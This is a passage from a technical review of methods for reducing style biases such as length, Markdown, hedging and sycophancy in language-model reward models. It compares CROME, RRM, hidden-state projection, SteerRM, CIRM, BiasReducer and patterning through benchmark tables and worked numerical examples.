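where p is the probability that the ordinary reward model gives to one answer winning. The target t is 1 if the label says that this answer wins and 0.5 for a tie. A rewritten pair therefore stays if the model gives the labelled winner less than an 80% chance, and a tie stays if the model gives either answer more than 70%.

Filtering by disagreement saves training time but raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 10 of 100 rewritten pairs have the wrong label, and the ordinary model confidently agrees with 80% of the right labels and none of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 18 correctly labelled pairs and all 10 wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 36%. This makes the automatic check on each rewrite very important.

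### RewardBench results

The researchers trained two types of model. The first gives each answer a single score, like the reward models described so far. The second, a pairwise model, takes both answers as input and predicts which is better. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

| Type | Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
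|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise | CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Single score | Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Single score | RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Single score | CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

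The pairwise CROME model beats RRM by 5.3 points on average, 12.4 in safety and 7.1 in reasoning. The June 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reported 5.4, 13.2 and 7.2. For models that score one answer at a time, the average gain is only 2.0 points, and CROME does worse than RRM on the hard chat questions. Across three base models and both types of reward model, the average gain over RRM ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 points.

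More than half of the pairwise gain comes from safety. This probably has more to do with what UltraFeedback lacks than with spurious features. When trained on 20,000 pairs from the Skywork preference data instead, the ordinary reward model already scored 88.7% in safety. CROME's lead over RRM in safety shrank to 1.2 points, and its average lead fell to 1.8 points. The published instructions for worsening an answer are also labelled "Non-Safety", which suggests that safety questions had separate instructions.

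CROME scored 63.6% overall on RewardBench 2, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for ordinary training. It was clearly better on factuality and safety, but about two points worse than the ordinary model on mathematics and following precise instructions.

Training RRM on more of the same kind of data didn't raise its accuracy to CROME's. With 50% more pairs, RRM's RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 82.5%, while CROME still reached 86.0% with a third fewer pairs. The researchers estimate that the Gemini rewrites cost about $120, on top of $300 for training.

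### reWordBench: higher accuracy, with a similar fall

Because reWordBench had not been released, the researchers rebuilt it from the instructions in its paper. On the transformed pairs, the pairwise CROME model averaged about 73% and RRM about 64%. The CROME paper reports a gain of 9.1 points and an improvement on 21 of the 23 transformations. For single-score models, the gain in the main comparison is 4.1 points.

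Three transformations that add a jailbreak prompt to safety questions account for about 60% of that 9.1-point gain. The median improvement across all transformations is 5.6 points, which is also the improvement on paraphrases. CROME already leads by 5.3 points on the untransformed pairs, so most of its advantage on paraphrases exists without the rewording. On one transformation, which appends the losing program's code to the winning program, CROME scored 31 points below RRM.

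The relative loss of accuracy is a better measure of robustness. Under the transformations, pairwise models lost 21.8% of their RewardBench accuracy with ordinary training, 21.5% with RRM and 19.8% with CROME. CROME therefore starts from a higher accuracy but remains nearly as sensitive as the others to changes that should not matter.

### Choosing and training responses with CROME

In the best-of-n tests, Gemma-2-9B generated the candidates and a pairwise reward model chose among them. GPT-4 then judged the selected responses, with instructions to focus on content over style and length. With 4 candidates, CROME's choice won 28% of comparisons with RRM's and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. On GSM8K, CROME also chose correct solutions slightly more often than either baseline.

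On WildGuardTest, a set of safety prompts, the researchers counted how often a harmful request succeeded.

| Candidates | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

The success rate rises with the number of candidates for all three reward models, so choosing from more responses makes the selected answers less safe even with CROME. The increase is smaller with CROME, but the rate is still rising at 32 candidates. The paper emphasises that CROME's advantage over the other models grows with more candidates.

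In the DPO experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, CROME's policy had the best length-controlled win rate, at 59.9%. Its answers were only 4% shorter than those of the policy from ordinary training. ODIN's policy wrote answers about half as long and won 41.5%.

### Do ties on unrelated questions remove a style bias?

CROME's ties assume that a preference for style will show itself even when neither answer is relevant. Consider two possible scores, where relevance is 1 for an answer to the question and 0 for an answer to some other question:

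added: r = c · relevance + b · length

conditional: r = relevance · (c + b · length)

The added score gives the longer answer to an unrelated question extra points unless b is zero, so training on ties pushes b towards zero. The conditional score gives both answers 0 whatever b is, so it satisfies every tie but can still reward length in relevant answers, which a policy learns to write.

Training would favour the conditional score if the raters were biased. In the 70% dataset with one tie per original pair, the lowest combined loss is 1.35 for the added score and 1.30 for the conditional score. The conditional score reaches a lower loss because it can fit both the raters' bias and the ties, whereas the added score can fit one better only by fitting the other worse.

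CROME's data require the reward model to respond to quality only in some contexts. On the question about global warming, the answer altered to say that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter must score below the original. If CROME pairs the same two answers with a question about serial cables, they must tie, although one is still wrong. The reward model can fit both labels only if it counts accuracy in relevant answers and not in irrelevant ones. A network that learns to do this for accuracy can also learn to count length only in relevant answers.

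*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* nearly concedes the point. It says that if a reward model has wrongly learned to favour bullet points, ties teach it that bullet points should be "rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant", which is the conditional bias. The filter makes the problem worse, because an ordinary reward model with a conditional bias already scores the two irrelevant answers about equally, so CROME discards the tie.

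The researchers also tested two kinds of tie on the original question. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase. The other pairs the chosen answer with a rewrite of the rejected one that matches the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. A model with a conditional bias would score the answers in these ties differently, since both are relevant. The table shows each version's gain over RRM in percentage points, for pairwise models.

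| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | RewardBench | Hard chat | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Ties on unrelated questions improve RewardBench accuracy, mostly on the hard chat questions. Some of those questions are adversarial, so a wrong answer may look good without following the instruction, and it helps if the model has learned that style can't make up for irrelevance. On reWordBench, however, a model trained with these ties does slightly worse than one trained without ties. The versions with ties on the original question all do better, and the one with matched content does best. We would expect this pattern if training on the unrelated questions left a conditional bias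 in place.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the differences are a few points and the ablation figures have no error bars. Training on paraphrases could also directly improve scores on a benchmark that contains them. On RewardBench, paraphrase and matched-content ties gave slightly lower accuracy than no ties, which contradicts the paper's statement that every kind of tie improves on the version without ties.

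A separate test of length is more favourable to CROME. On RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, CROME was right 83.2% of the time, RRM 67.7% and the ordinary model 63.5%. Some of this gain may come from safety pairs, where the correct answer is often a one-line refusal and the wrong one is pages of harmful instructions. The researchers don't report results for pairs in which the correct answer is much longer, so the test can't rule out a bias towards short answers.

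The ties may contribute little to this result too. Gemini's list of qualities for the question about global warming includes conciseness, so CROME trains the reward model to prefer the original answer to a padded version of it. For questions like this, the rewrites directly train the reward model against verbosity. The researchers describe CROME as needing no knowledge of the spurious features, but Gemini supplies that knowledge about length when it lists conciseness as a quality.

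A more direct test would be to score long and short versions of the same answer, first under its own question and then under an unrelated one. If the ties work as intended, length should not affect the score in either case. A conditional bias would appear only under the answer's own question.

### Relying on the rewriting model

The rewriting model has a large effect on the results. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, CROME's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench. CROME still beat RRM on both, but its lead was about half as large on RewardBench and well under half as large on reWordBench. The researchers conclude that the gains come from the causal framework, but these figures suggest that the rewriting model contributes at least as much.

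The CROME paper also tests whether CROME merely copies the judgement of the model that writes its training rewrites. Gemini and Gemma judged RewardBench directly, without a list of attributes or special instructions. Gemini scored 85.0%, about three points below the CROME model trained on its rewrites, and Gemma scored 83.0%, about two points below its own CROME model. The CROME models therefore learned something beyond Gemini's and Gemma's direct verdicts. In safety, though, CROME's 87.0% is almost the same as Gemini's 86.3%, as one would expect if the reward model had mainly learned Gemini's standards there.

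Different rewriting models also identify different quality attributes. On a sample of 50 questions, an average of 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes identified by Gemini and Gemma matched, depending on which language model compared them. The choice of attributes affects accuracy, which dropped when the researchers replaced them with a fixed list: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice.

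Rewrites can also change more than the intended attribute. For the question about global warming, Gemini had to make a good answer less concise. The original answer said that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but the padded version added the contradictory claim that cleared land causes warming by reflecting sunlight back. The automatic check passed this rewrite. A reward model trained on the pair may learn to reject the padding, the contradiction or both.

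The same process can reintroduce a length bias. In this example, improving accuracy, completeness or clarity makes the answer longer, and reducing completeness or clarity makes it shorter, so the better answer is the longer one in all five of these pairs. The researchers recognise that some spurious features change along with the causal ones, and they rely on ties on unrelated questions to neutralise the effect. Those ties would not remove a bias towards longer answers that applies only when the answers are relevant to the question.

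RATE compares two rewrites, but CROME and Kim and colleagues compare a rewrite with an original, so the writing habits of GPT-4o-mini or Gemini appear on only one side of each pair. CROME balances rewrites that win against rewrites that lose, which offsets a general habit, such as a preferred tone. It can't offset a change that accompanies improvement, such as longer explanations, because the longer answer then wins whether the rewrite improves the original or degrades it.

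## Removing style features from an existing reward model

CROME, CausalRM and the other methods described so far all require training a reward model. In 2026, several groups instead edited reward models that were already trained. They collected responses that differed in a style feature, such as length or Markdown, and looked for a direction in the hidden state, a set of neurons or a set of learned features that responded to the difference. They then suppressed it while the model scored a response, or adjusted the reward head so that it no longer affected the score. These methods make little use of preference labels, because the researchers decide what counts as style when they choose which responses to compare.

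### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues, who carried out the 2026 audit, use the simplest version. To find a direction for length, they take correct solutions to school mathematics problems and longer rewrites of the same solutions. They average the hidden states of each group and subtract:

p = average h of long versions − average h of short versions, scaled to length 1

They then remove the part of every hidden state that lies along p:

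h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p, which is null-space projection. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, the first for length and the second for correctness. The style direction is (1, 0) and the reward weights are (0.5, 1).

| Response | Hidden state | Score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (1, 4) | 4.5 | (0, 4) | 4 |
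| Long, wrong | (6, 3) | 6 | (0, 3) | 3 |

The long answer originally wins because its extra length is worth 2.5 points, while the short answer's advantage in correctness is worth only one. After the projection, the short, correct answer wins by one point.

If the head is linear, a developer can get the same scores by removing the part of the weights that lies along p instead of changing the hidden state. In this example, that changes the weights from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1). The edited head gives the long and short versions used to find p the same average score, but lengthening an individual response can still raise or lower its score.

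### The effect on each bias

The table shows how many percentage points more often each reward model picked the correct solution when that solution was long than when it was short. It also shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Long minus short, before | Long minus short, after | RewardBench 2, before | RewardBench 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
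| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 89.4% | 89.5% |

The same procedure reduced both DeBERTa's preference for long answers and the newer models' penalty on them, because the projection removes the length direction whether the reward head weights it positively or negatively. DeBERTa then chose the correct solution less than half the time at either length, so its choices had depended on little except length. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change was too small to be statistically significant.

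The direction came from the same kind of mathematics problem as the test, so RewardBench 2 is a better check of whether the direction generalises. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the AllenAI model, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as expected after removing a penalty on long answers.

The edit for hedging worked best. Before the edit, adding a phrase of doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones by between 9 and 31 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 2-point drop to a 4-point gain. Averaged over four question sets, Skywork-Llama-8B originally favoured the direct version of an answer over the hedged one 98% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 94% when it couldn't. After the edit, the figures were 65% and 39%. The bias against hedging had hidden a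 sensible tendency to favour hedged answers when the model was likely to be wrong.

Position bias fell less consistently. On mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions fell from 28 points to 4 for DeBERTa and from 11 to 8 for the AllenAI model, but stayed at about 8 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-n selection

Fein and colleagues' combined edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models from 70.1% to 69.3%. They tested whether the loss was smaller than five points and concluded that the edits don't significantly degrade accuracy. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. But no model lost more than 2.3 points, whether the edits were applied alone or combined.

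They also tested best-of-n selection, with 64 candidates per prompt from a small Llama model. On 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, the average correlation between score and length within a prompt, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The responses selected after the edit won 51.1% of length-controlled comparisons with those selected before it. Four reward models improved, but the AllenAI model's selections won only 46.2%.

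For comparison, they tried the length correction that raised FsfairX's Hard accuracy by 30 points on RM-Bench. It cut the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation within prompts was 0.12, slightly higher than with no correction. ODIN's reward also depended on length within prompts despite a low correlation across them.

On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average of the other four models stayed at about 69.4%. The scores of those four had almost no correlation with length on these candidates, so there was little length bias to remove.

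### When style and quality share a direction

The worked example assumed that the long and short responses differed only in length. Suppose instead that the longer responses are also better, so the average difference is (4, 3) and p is (0.8, 0.6). Projection now changes the reward weights from (0.5, 1) to (−0.3, 0.4).

| Response | Hidden state | Original score | Clean projection | Mixed projection |
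|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, worse | (1, 3) | 3.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Long, better | (6, 5) | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |

The mixed projection gives quality less than half its original weight and penalises length, so the worse answer gets the higher reward. It treats the improvement that came with length as part of the style and removes the two together.

This could happen in the AlpacaEval experiment, where Fein and colleagues found the length direction by comparing the two longest of 64 responses to each prompt with the two shortest. The long and short responses may also differ in detail, relevance and correctness. These other differences might help explain the AllenAI model's poor result, although nobody has tested that explanation.

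The mathematics rewrites isolate style better because they keep the answer fixed. But they still contain more explanation, and the projection removes the average reward for it. That is reasonable when the goal is a correct answer, but not when a student wants to understand the method.

The problem also appears in how real models score expressions of confidence. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label correlated with whether the reward model had identified the right answer. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose response to the labels evidently contained useful information as well as bias. At α = 0.5, Skywork-Llama-8B kept its original correlation. A developer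 would need questions with known answers to find the right projection strength for each model.

For sycophancy, the researchers removed the direction that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. In the AllenAI model, agreement with wrong suggestions barely changed, from 52% to 50% on average over the four question sets. On questions the model got wrong without a suggestion, the share it got right after a correct suggestion fell from 82% to 28%.

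Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the hidden state alone to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The two kinds of agreement therefore look much alike in the hidden state, which makes it hard to remove only one. A reward model needs to judge whether the user is right, and the agreement direction alone doesn't provide that information.

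The researchers also classify a preference for particular language models' writing styles as a bias that resists linear edits, but their evidence for this is weaker. A linear classifier detected these styles with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62. For length in the smallest Skywork model, the AUROC was still 0.77 after the same edit. These results don't show that writing style is harder to remove than length, although removing it might also damage something useful.

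### Sparse autoencoders and SteerRM

One way to separate style from quality is to break the hidden state into smaller pieces before editing it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the feature activations f, a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them, and training minimises

Loss = ‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁

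The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the activations' sizes, so the autoencoder uses a feature only if doing so improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. Sun and colleagues use ready-made autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, which have 131,072 features for a hidden state of 4,096 entries. In the layers they edit, 34 to 50 features are typically active.

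SteerRM, their method, suppresses features that respond to Markdown:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown and strips the markup to give plain versions with the same words.
2. For each feature, the researchers subtract its average activation on the plain version from its activation on the Markdown version.
3. They compute the mean and the spread of these differences over the 500 pairs, rescale each to run from 0 to 1 across all features, and divide the mean by the spread. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
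4. They keep the ten highest-scoring features and set them to zero whenever the model scores a response.

Dividing the mean by the spread favours features that respond consistently. A feature with a rescaled mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2 scores 3, while one with a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6 scores 1.5. The stronger feature might respond to something that only some Markdown answers contain, such as code. But the ratio can also favour a feature that barely responds but does so evenly, so the choice of constant matters.

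Sun and colleagues search only the first ten layers because their autoencoders come from the base language model and reconstruct a reward model's hidden states poorly beyond those layers. Most of the features that respond to formatting are in layers 1 to 3.

Across six reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy on the RM-Bench Hard split by 7.3 points on average. It lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 points and Normal accuracy by 1.0. Normal accuracy fell for all six models, so the edit probably slightly impairs their judgement of content. Some of this damage may come from the autoencoder, because SteerRM replaces the hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction. Running the benchmark with reconstructed hidden states but no suppressed features would show how much.

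The edit also raised a Gemma-based GRM's Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%. GRM's training preserves the language model's features, and SteerRM then suppresses a few of them, so the two methods can complement each other.

### Whether the sparse features are necessary

Sun and colleagues also tried editing the hidden states directly. At each layer, they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain responses. This lowered average accuracy from about 70% to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that sparse features are necessary for debiasing.

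Their experiment subtracts a fixed vector, which shifts every response equally, including those without any Markdown. It therefore doesn't test null-space projection, which removes an amount that depends on how much of the style each response contains. If they subtracted the vector just before a linear head, the rankings wouldn't change. In the worked example, subtracting (3, 0) from both hidden states lowers the scores from 4.5 and 6 to 3 and 4.5, and the wrong answer still wins by 1.5.

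Subtraction in earlier layers does change rankings, because the rest of the network is non-linear. Repeating it at each layer may remove the same difference several times, because each layer passes much of its hidden state on to the next. After the subtraction, one reward model scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, which indicates a strong bias against elaborate answers. The projections of Fein and colleagues barely reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, so some style biases can be removed without sparse features.

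Sparse features can also mix style with content. One feature that SteerRM identified responds to headings and code blocks, which are common in software documentation. When the researchers took the features they found in a Skywork model and suppressed them in Tulu, another reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. Suppressing Tulu's own features gave a much smaller gain on Hard and left Normal almost unchanged. The same features therefore exist in both models, but the two reward heads use them differently.

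### CIRM: holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words the response has in common with the prompt. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of each feature. They select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and fix their activations at the median whenever the model scores a response.

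Both responses in a pair then have the same values for these neurons, so the neurons can't directly cause a difference in score. Shinoda and colleagues call the remaining difference a controlled direct effect, the term in causal inference for the effect of one variable on another while an intermediate variable is held fixed. This interpretation assumes that the selected neurons carry only style. But Shinoda and colleagues chose them by correlation across different responses, so a neuron that tracks useful detail could be selected as a length neuron. Most of the selected neurons are in early layers, and later layers could also recover the length from neurons that CIRM doesn't change.

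CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter GRM model and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues report that this made the models less sensitive to style with no trade-off in accuracy. However, the table that splits RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred response had more or fewer paragraphs contradicts this.

| Reward model | More paragraphs, before | More paragraphs, after | Fewer paragraphs, before | Fewer paragraphs, after |
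|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 92.8% | 93.7% | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| FsfairX | 93.2% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 74.9% |

Both models became more accurate when the paragraph count favoured the right answer and less accurate when it favoured the wrong one. The changes are small, but the edit should have had the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that the edits for different biases interact.

The improvements are small too. When the preferred response was shorter, accuracy rose by about 0.1 percentage points for each model. For exclamation marks, FsfairX gained one percentage point on the unbiased pairs, which is consistent with one more correct answer out of 97. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character raised FsfairX's accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred response from 77.9% to 85.1%. This length penalty also raised its overall RewardBench accuracy from 86.7% to 89.7%, while CIRM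 raised it to 86.8%.

CIRM may have had so little effect partly because of how the researchers tuned it. They chose the number of neurons for each bias on the same 500 examples, running 100 trials over 16,807 possible combinations. The correct response in RewardBench is often the more elaborate one, so tuning for accuracy there gives little reason to remove style cues. For FsfairX, the search selected very few neurons, and when the edited model labelled new pairs, it still favoured the longer response 63% of the time.

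### BiasReducer: choosing edits for each dataset

The importance of a bias depends on the responses that a reward model has to compare. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, therefore prepare several edits in advance and choose among them for each new dataset. (This is a different group from the one behind RM-Bench.)

The method starts with a list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each one, it trains a coordinate in a sparse autoencoder to track natural differences in the attribute, and uses controlled rewrites to determine which way the coordinate should point. A separate loss term captures changes common to all the rewrites, so that the coordinate doesn't learn the rewriting model's side effects as part of the attribute. RATE addresses the same problem by comparing two rewrites.

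The edit changes only the reward head. With c for the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's coordinate, the new weights are

w′ = w − λ · [(w · c)/(c · c)] · c

Setting λ = 1 gives the same result as null-space projection along c, except that the published formula adds a small constant to the denominator. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

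The accuracy limit helps stop the correction from removing useful information, but it can also stop it from removing a bias. If the raters favoured long answers, removing length from the score makes the model worse at predicting their choices, so the limit would restrict the correction most where the labels are most biased.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes once by how strongly each one varies with the original score and once by how much its edit changes the scores. It then adds the two ranks.

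| Attribute | Rank by link with score | Rank by effect of edit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sycophancy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Confidence | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In this invented example, length has the lowest sum, so the simpler version of BiasReducer would apply only the length edit. The other version combines several edits, starting from the top of the list.

Across five reward models, the version with several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the RM-Bench Hard split, by 18.0 on human comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The version with a single edit gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the same tests. Further training with a procedure based on RRM gained only 4.2 points on the Hard split.

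The choice of edits doesn't use any labels from the new dataset, so it can't depend on whether an attribute helps or misleads the reward model. On a dataset where longer answers are better, length would also be strongly linked to the score, and BiasReducer could remove its effect. The main tests are not designed to reveal this problem. RM-Bench Hard and the style-conflict set contain comparisons in which style favours the wrong answer, so penalising style improves accuracy there. Results on the Easy and Normal pairs would show how much of the gain comes from better judgement.

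### Patterning: retraining on reweighted pairs

A developer can also change how much each existing training pair counts, instead of editing the finished model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), a different group from the one behind CRM, do this in *Patterning in Practice* for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. Their method, patterning, trains the model once, estimates how each pair affects its biases, and retrains it with the pairs reweighted.

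The estimate for each pair is its susceptibility. The researchers sample many sets of weights close to those of the trained model, and measure how the loss on the pair varies with the loss on a benchmark:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If samples that do better than usual on a pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

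Suppose three training pairs have susceptibilities of −2, 1 and 0 for the Hard loss, and the aim is to lower that loss by one unit. Many combinations of weight changes would do this. Patterning uses a matrix operation called the pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest combination, measured by the sum of squares. Here it is +0.4, −0.2 and 0, because

(−2 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.2) + (0 × 0) = −1

In the experiments, the researchers set targets for several benchmark losses at once and used a separate constant to control the strength of the reweighting. The simpler target covers the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench, with a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. A more detailed target divides each split into five domains, giving 15 losses. The calculation holds only for small changes, so the researchers had to retrain the model to see whether the new weights worked.

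With the three-loss target, Hard accuracy rose 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five training runs. The table compares the percentage-point changes on RM-Bench with those from the editing methods. The base models differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| CIRM | GRM, 2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
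| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| SteerRM | Average of six | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Patterning, 3 losses | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, 15 losses | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

The simpler target produced the largest gain on Hard, but an almost equal loss on Easy. The model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content. The 15-loss target did better, raising overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. The penalty of 0.001 points per character did about as well on FsfairX, and it requires no retraining or access to the network's internals.

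The target for patterning came from RM-Bench, so results on that benchmark are not an independent test. The more detailed 15-loss target gave better overall results on RM-Bench than the three-loss target, but it reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more (4.3 points versus 1.4). This suggests that the reweighting may partly fit features specific to RM-Bench.

Patterning makes side effects easier to trace, because every change in weight applies to a particular training pair. The three-loss target made accuracy collapse on safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the link with an ablation, and used this diagnosis to design the 15-loss target.

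Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion versions without being recalculated, and partly reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore compute the weights on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. Their transfer between models also suggests that the susceptibilities reflect properties of the pairs as well as quirks of one network.

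### Biases outside the list

Removing a known bias can leave others in place. SteerRM targets only Markdown, while RM-Bench also varies length. In the main Skywork model, the edit reduced the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 41.6 to 27.4 points, so the model still responded strongly to style. Sun and colleagues could extend the edit to length, but they would first have to know that length affects the model's scores.

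Removing one bias can also make a reward model worse at choosing between responses if that bias had been offsetting another. Suppose a model gives 0.5 points per unit of length, 0.8 per unit of confident tone and 1 per unit of quality.

| Response | Length | Confident tone | Quality | Original score | Without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

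The original model chooses A, which is better. After an edit perfectly removes length, the model chooses B because of B's confident tone. A developer who tested only for length bias would record the edit as a success. This is one way the edits in CIRM could interact.

BiasReducer chooses among a fixed set of attributes, so it can't correct for one that its designers left out. Patterning doesn't require anyone to name a feature, but someone has to build a benchmark in which the bias leads to wrong answers. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, so a target based on it gives little information about bias toward hedging or agreeing with the user.

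Sparse autoencoders could help with the search, because researchers can rank features by their effect on the score before deciding what any of them means. They would still need to interpret the features carefully. GPT-4o-mini described one of SteerRM's features as references to data structures and functions in programming, but the text that activated the feature most strongly showed that it responds to the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis. Someone relying on that description might have kept the feature as a sign of useful technical content.

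## What happens when a policy is trained against a corrected reward

A correction can look almost complete on benchmark pairs but leave a small bias that has a much larger effect once a policy trains against the score. Suppose a method removes 90% of the length bias in the earlier example, so 100 extra words add 0.085 points instead of 0.85. If the responses in each pair differ by 100 words, and the rest of the score gap varies across pairs with a standard deviation of one point, the remaining bias changes the winner in only about 3% of pairs, so it would barely show up on a benchmark.

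For the policy, assume that length is unrelated to everything else the reward model scores, and that the reference model's responses vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, following a normal distribution. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which changes the average length by

shift = variance of length × points per word / β

With β = 0.05, the shift is 100² × 0.00085 / 0.05 = 170 words. The correction makes the shift ten times smaller, but 170 words is still a lot for a bias that the benchmark hardly detects. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective limits the shift.

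A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs depends on how often a bias outweighs the other differences between two existing responses. A policy writes its own responses, so it can add more of any feature that still raises its reward. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that strong optimisation also moves a policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score. A bias measured on ordinary responses may therefore understate the bias that the policy eventually encounters during training.

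### Benchmark accuracy and policy results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether benchmark scores predict policy results. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. For the best-of-n test, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and each of 113 reward models selected one of the 16. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

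Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models that developers now deploy.

They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

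| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 65.9–69.1 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 33.1–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 70.1–71.2 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 66.1–67.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

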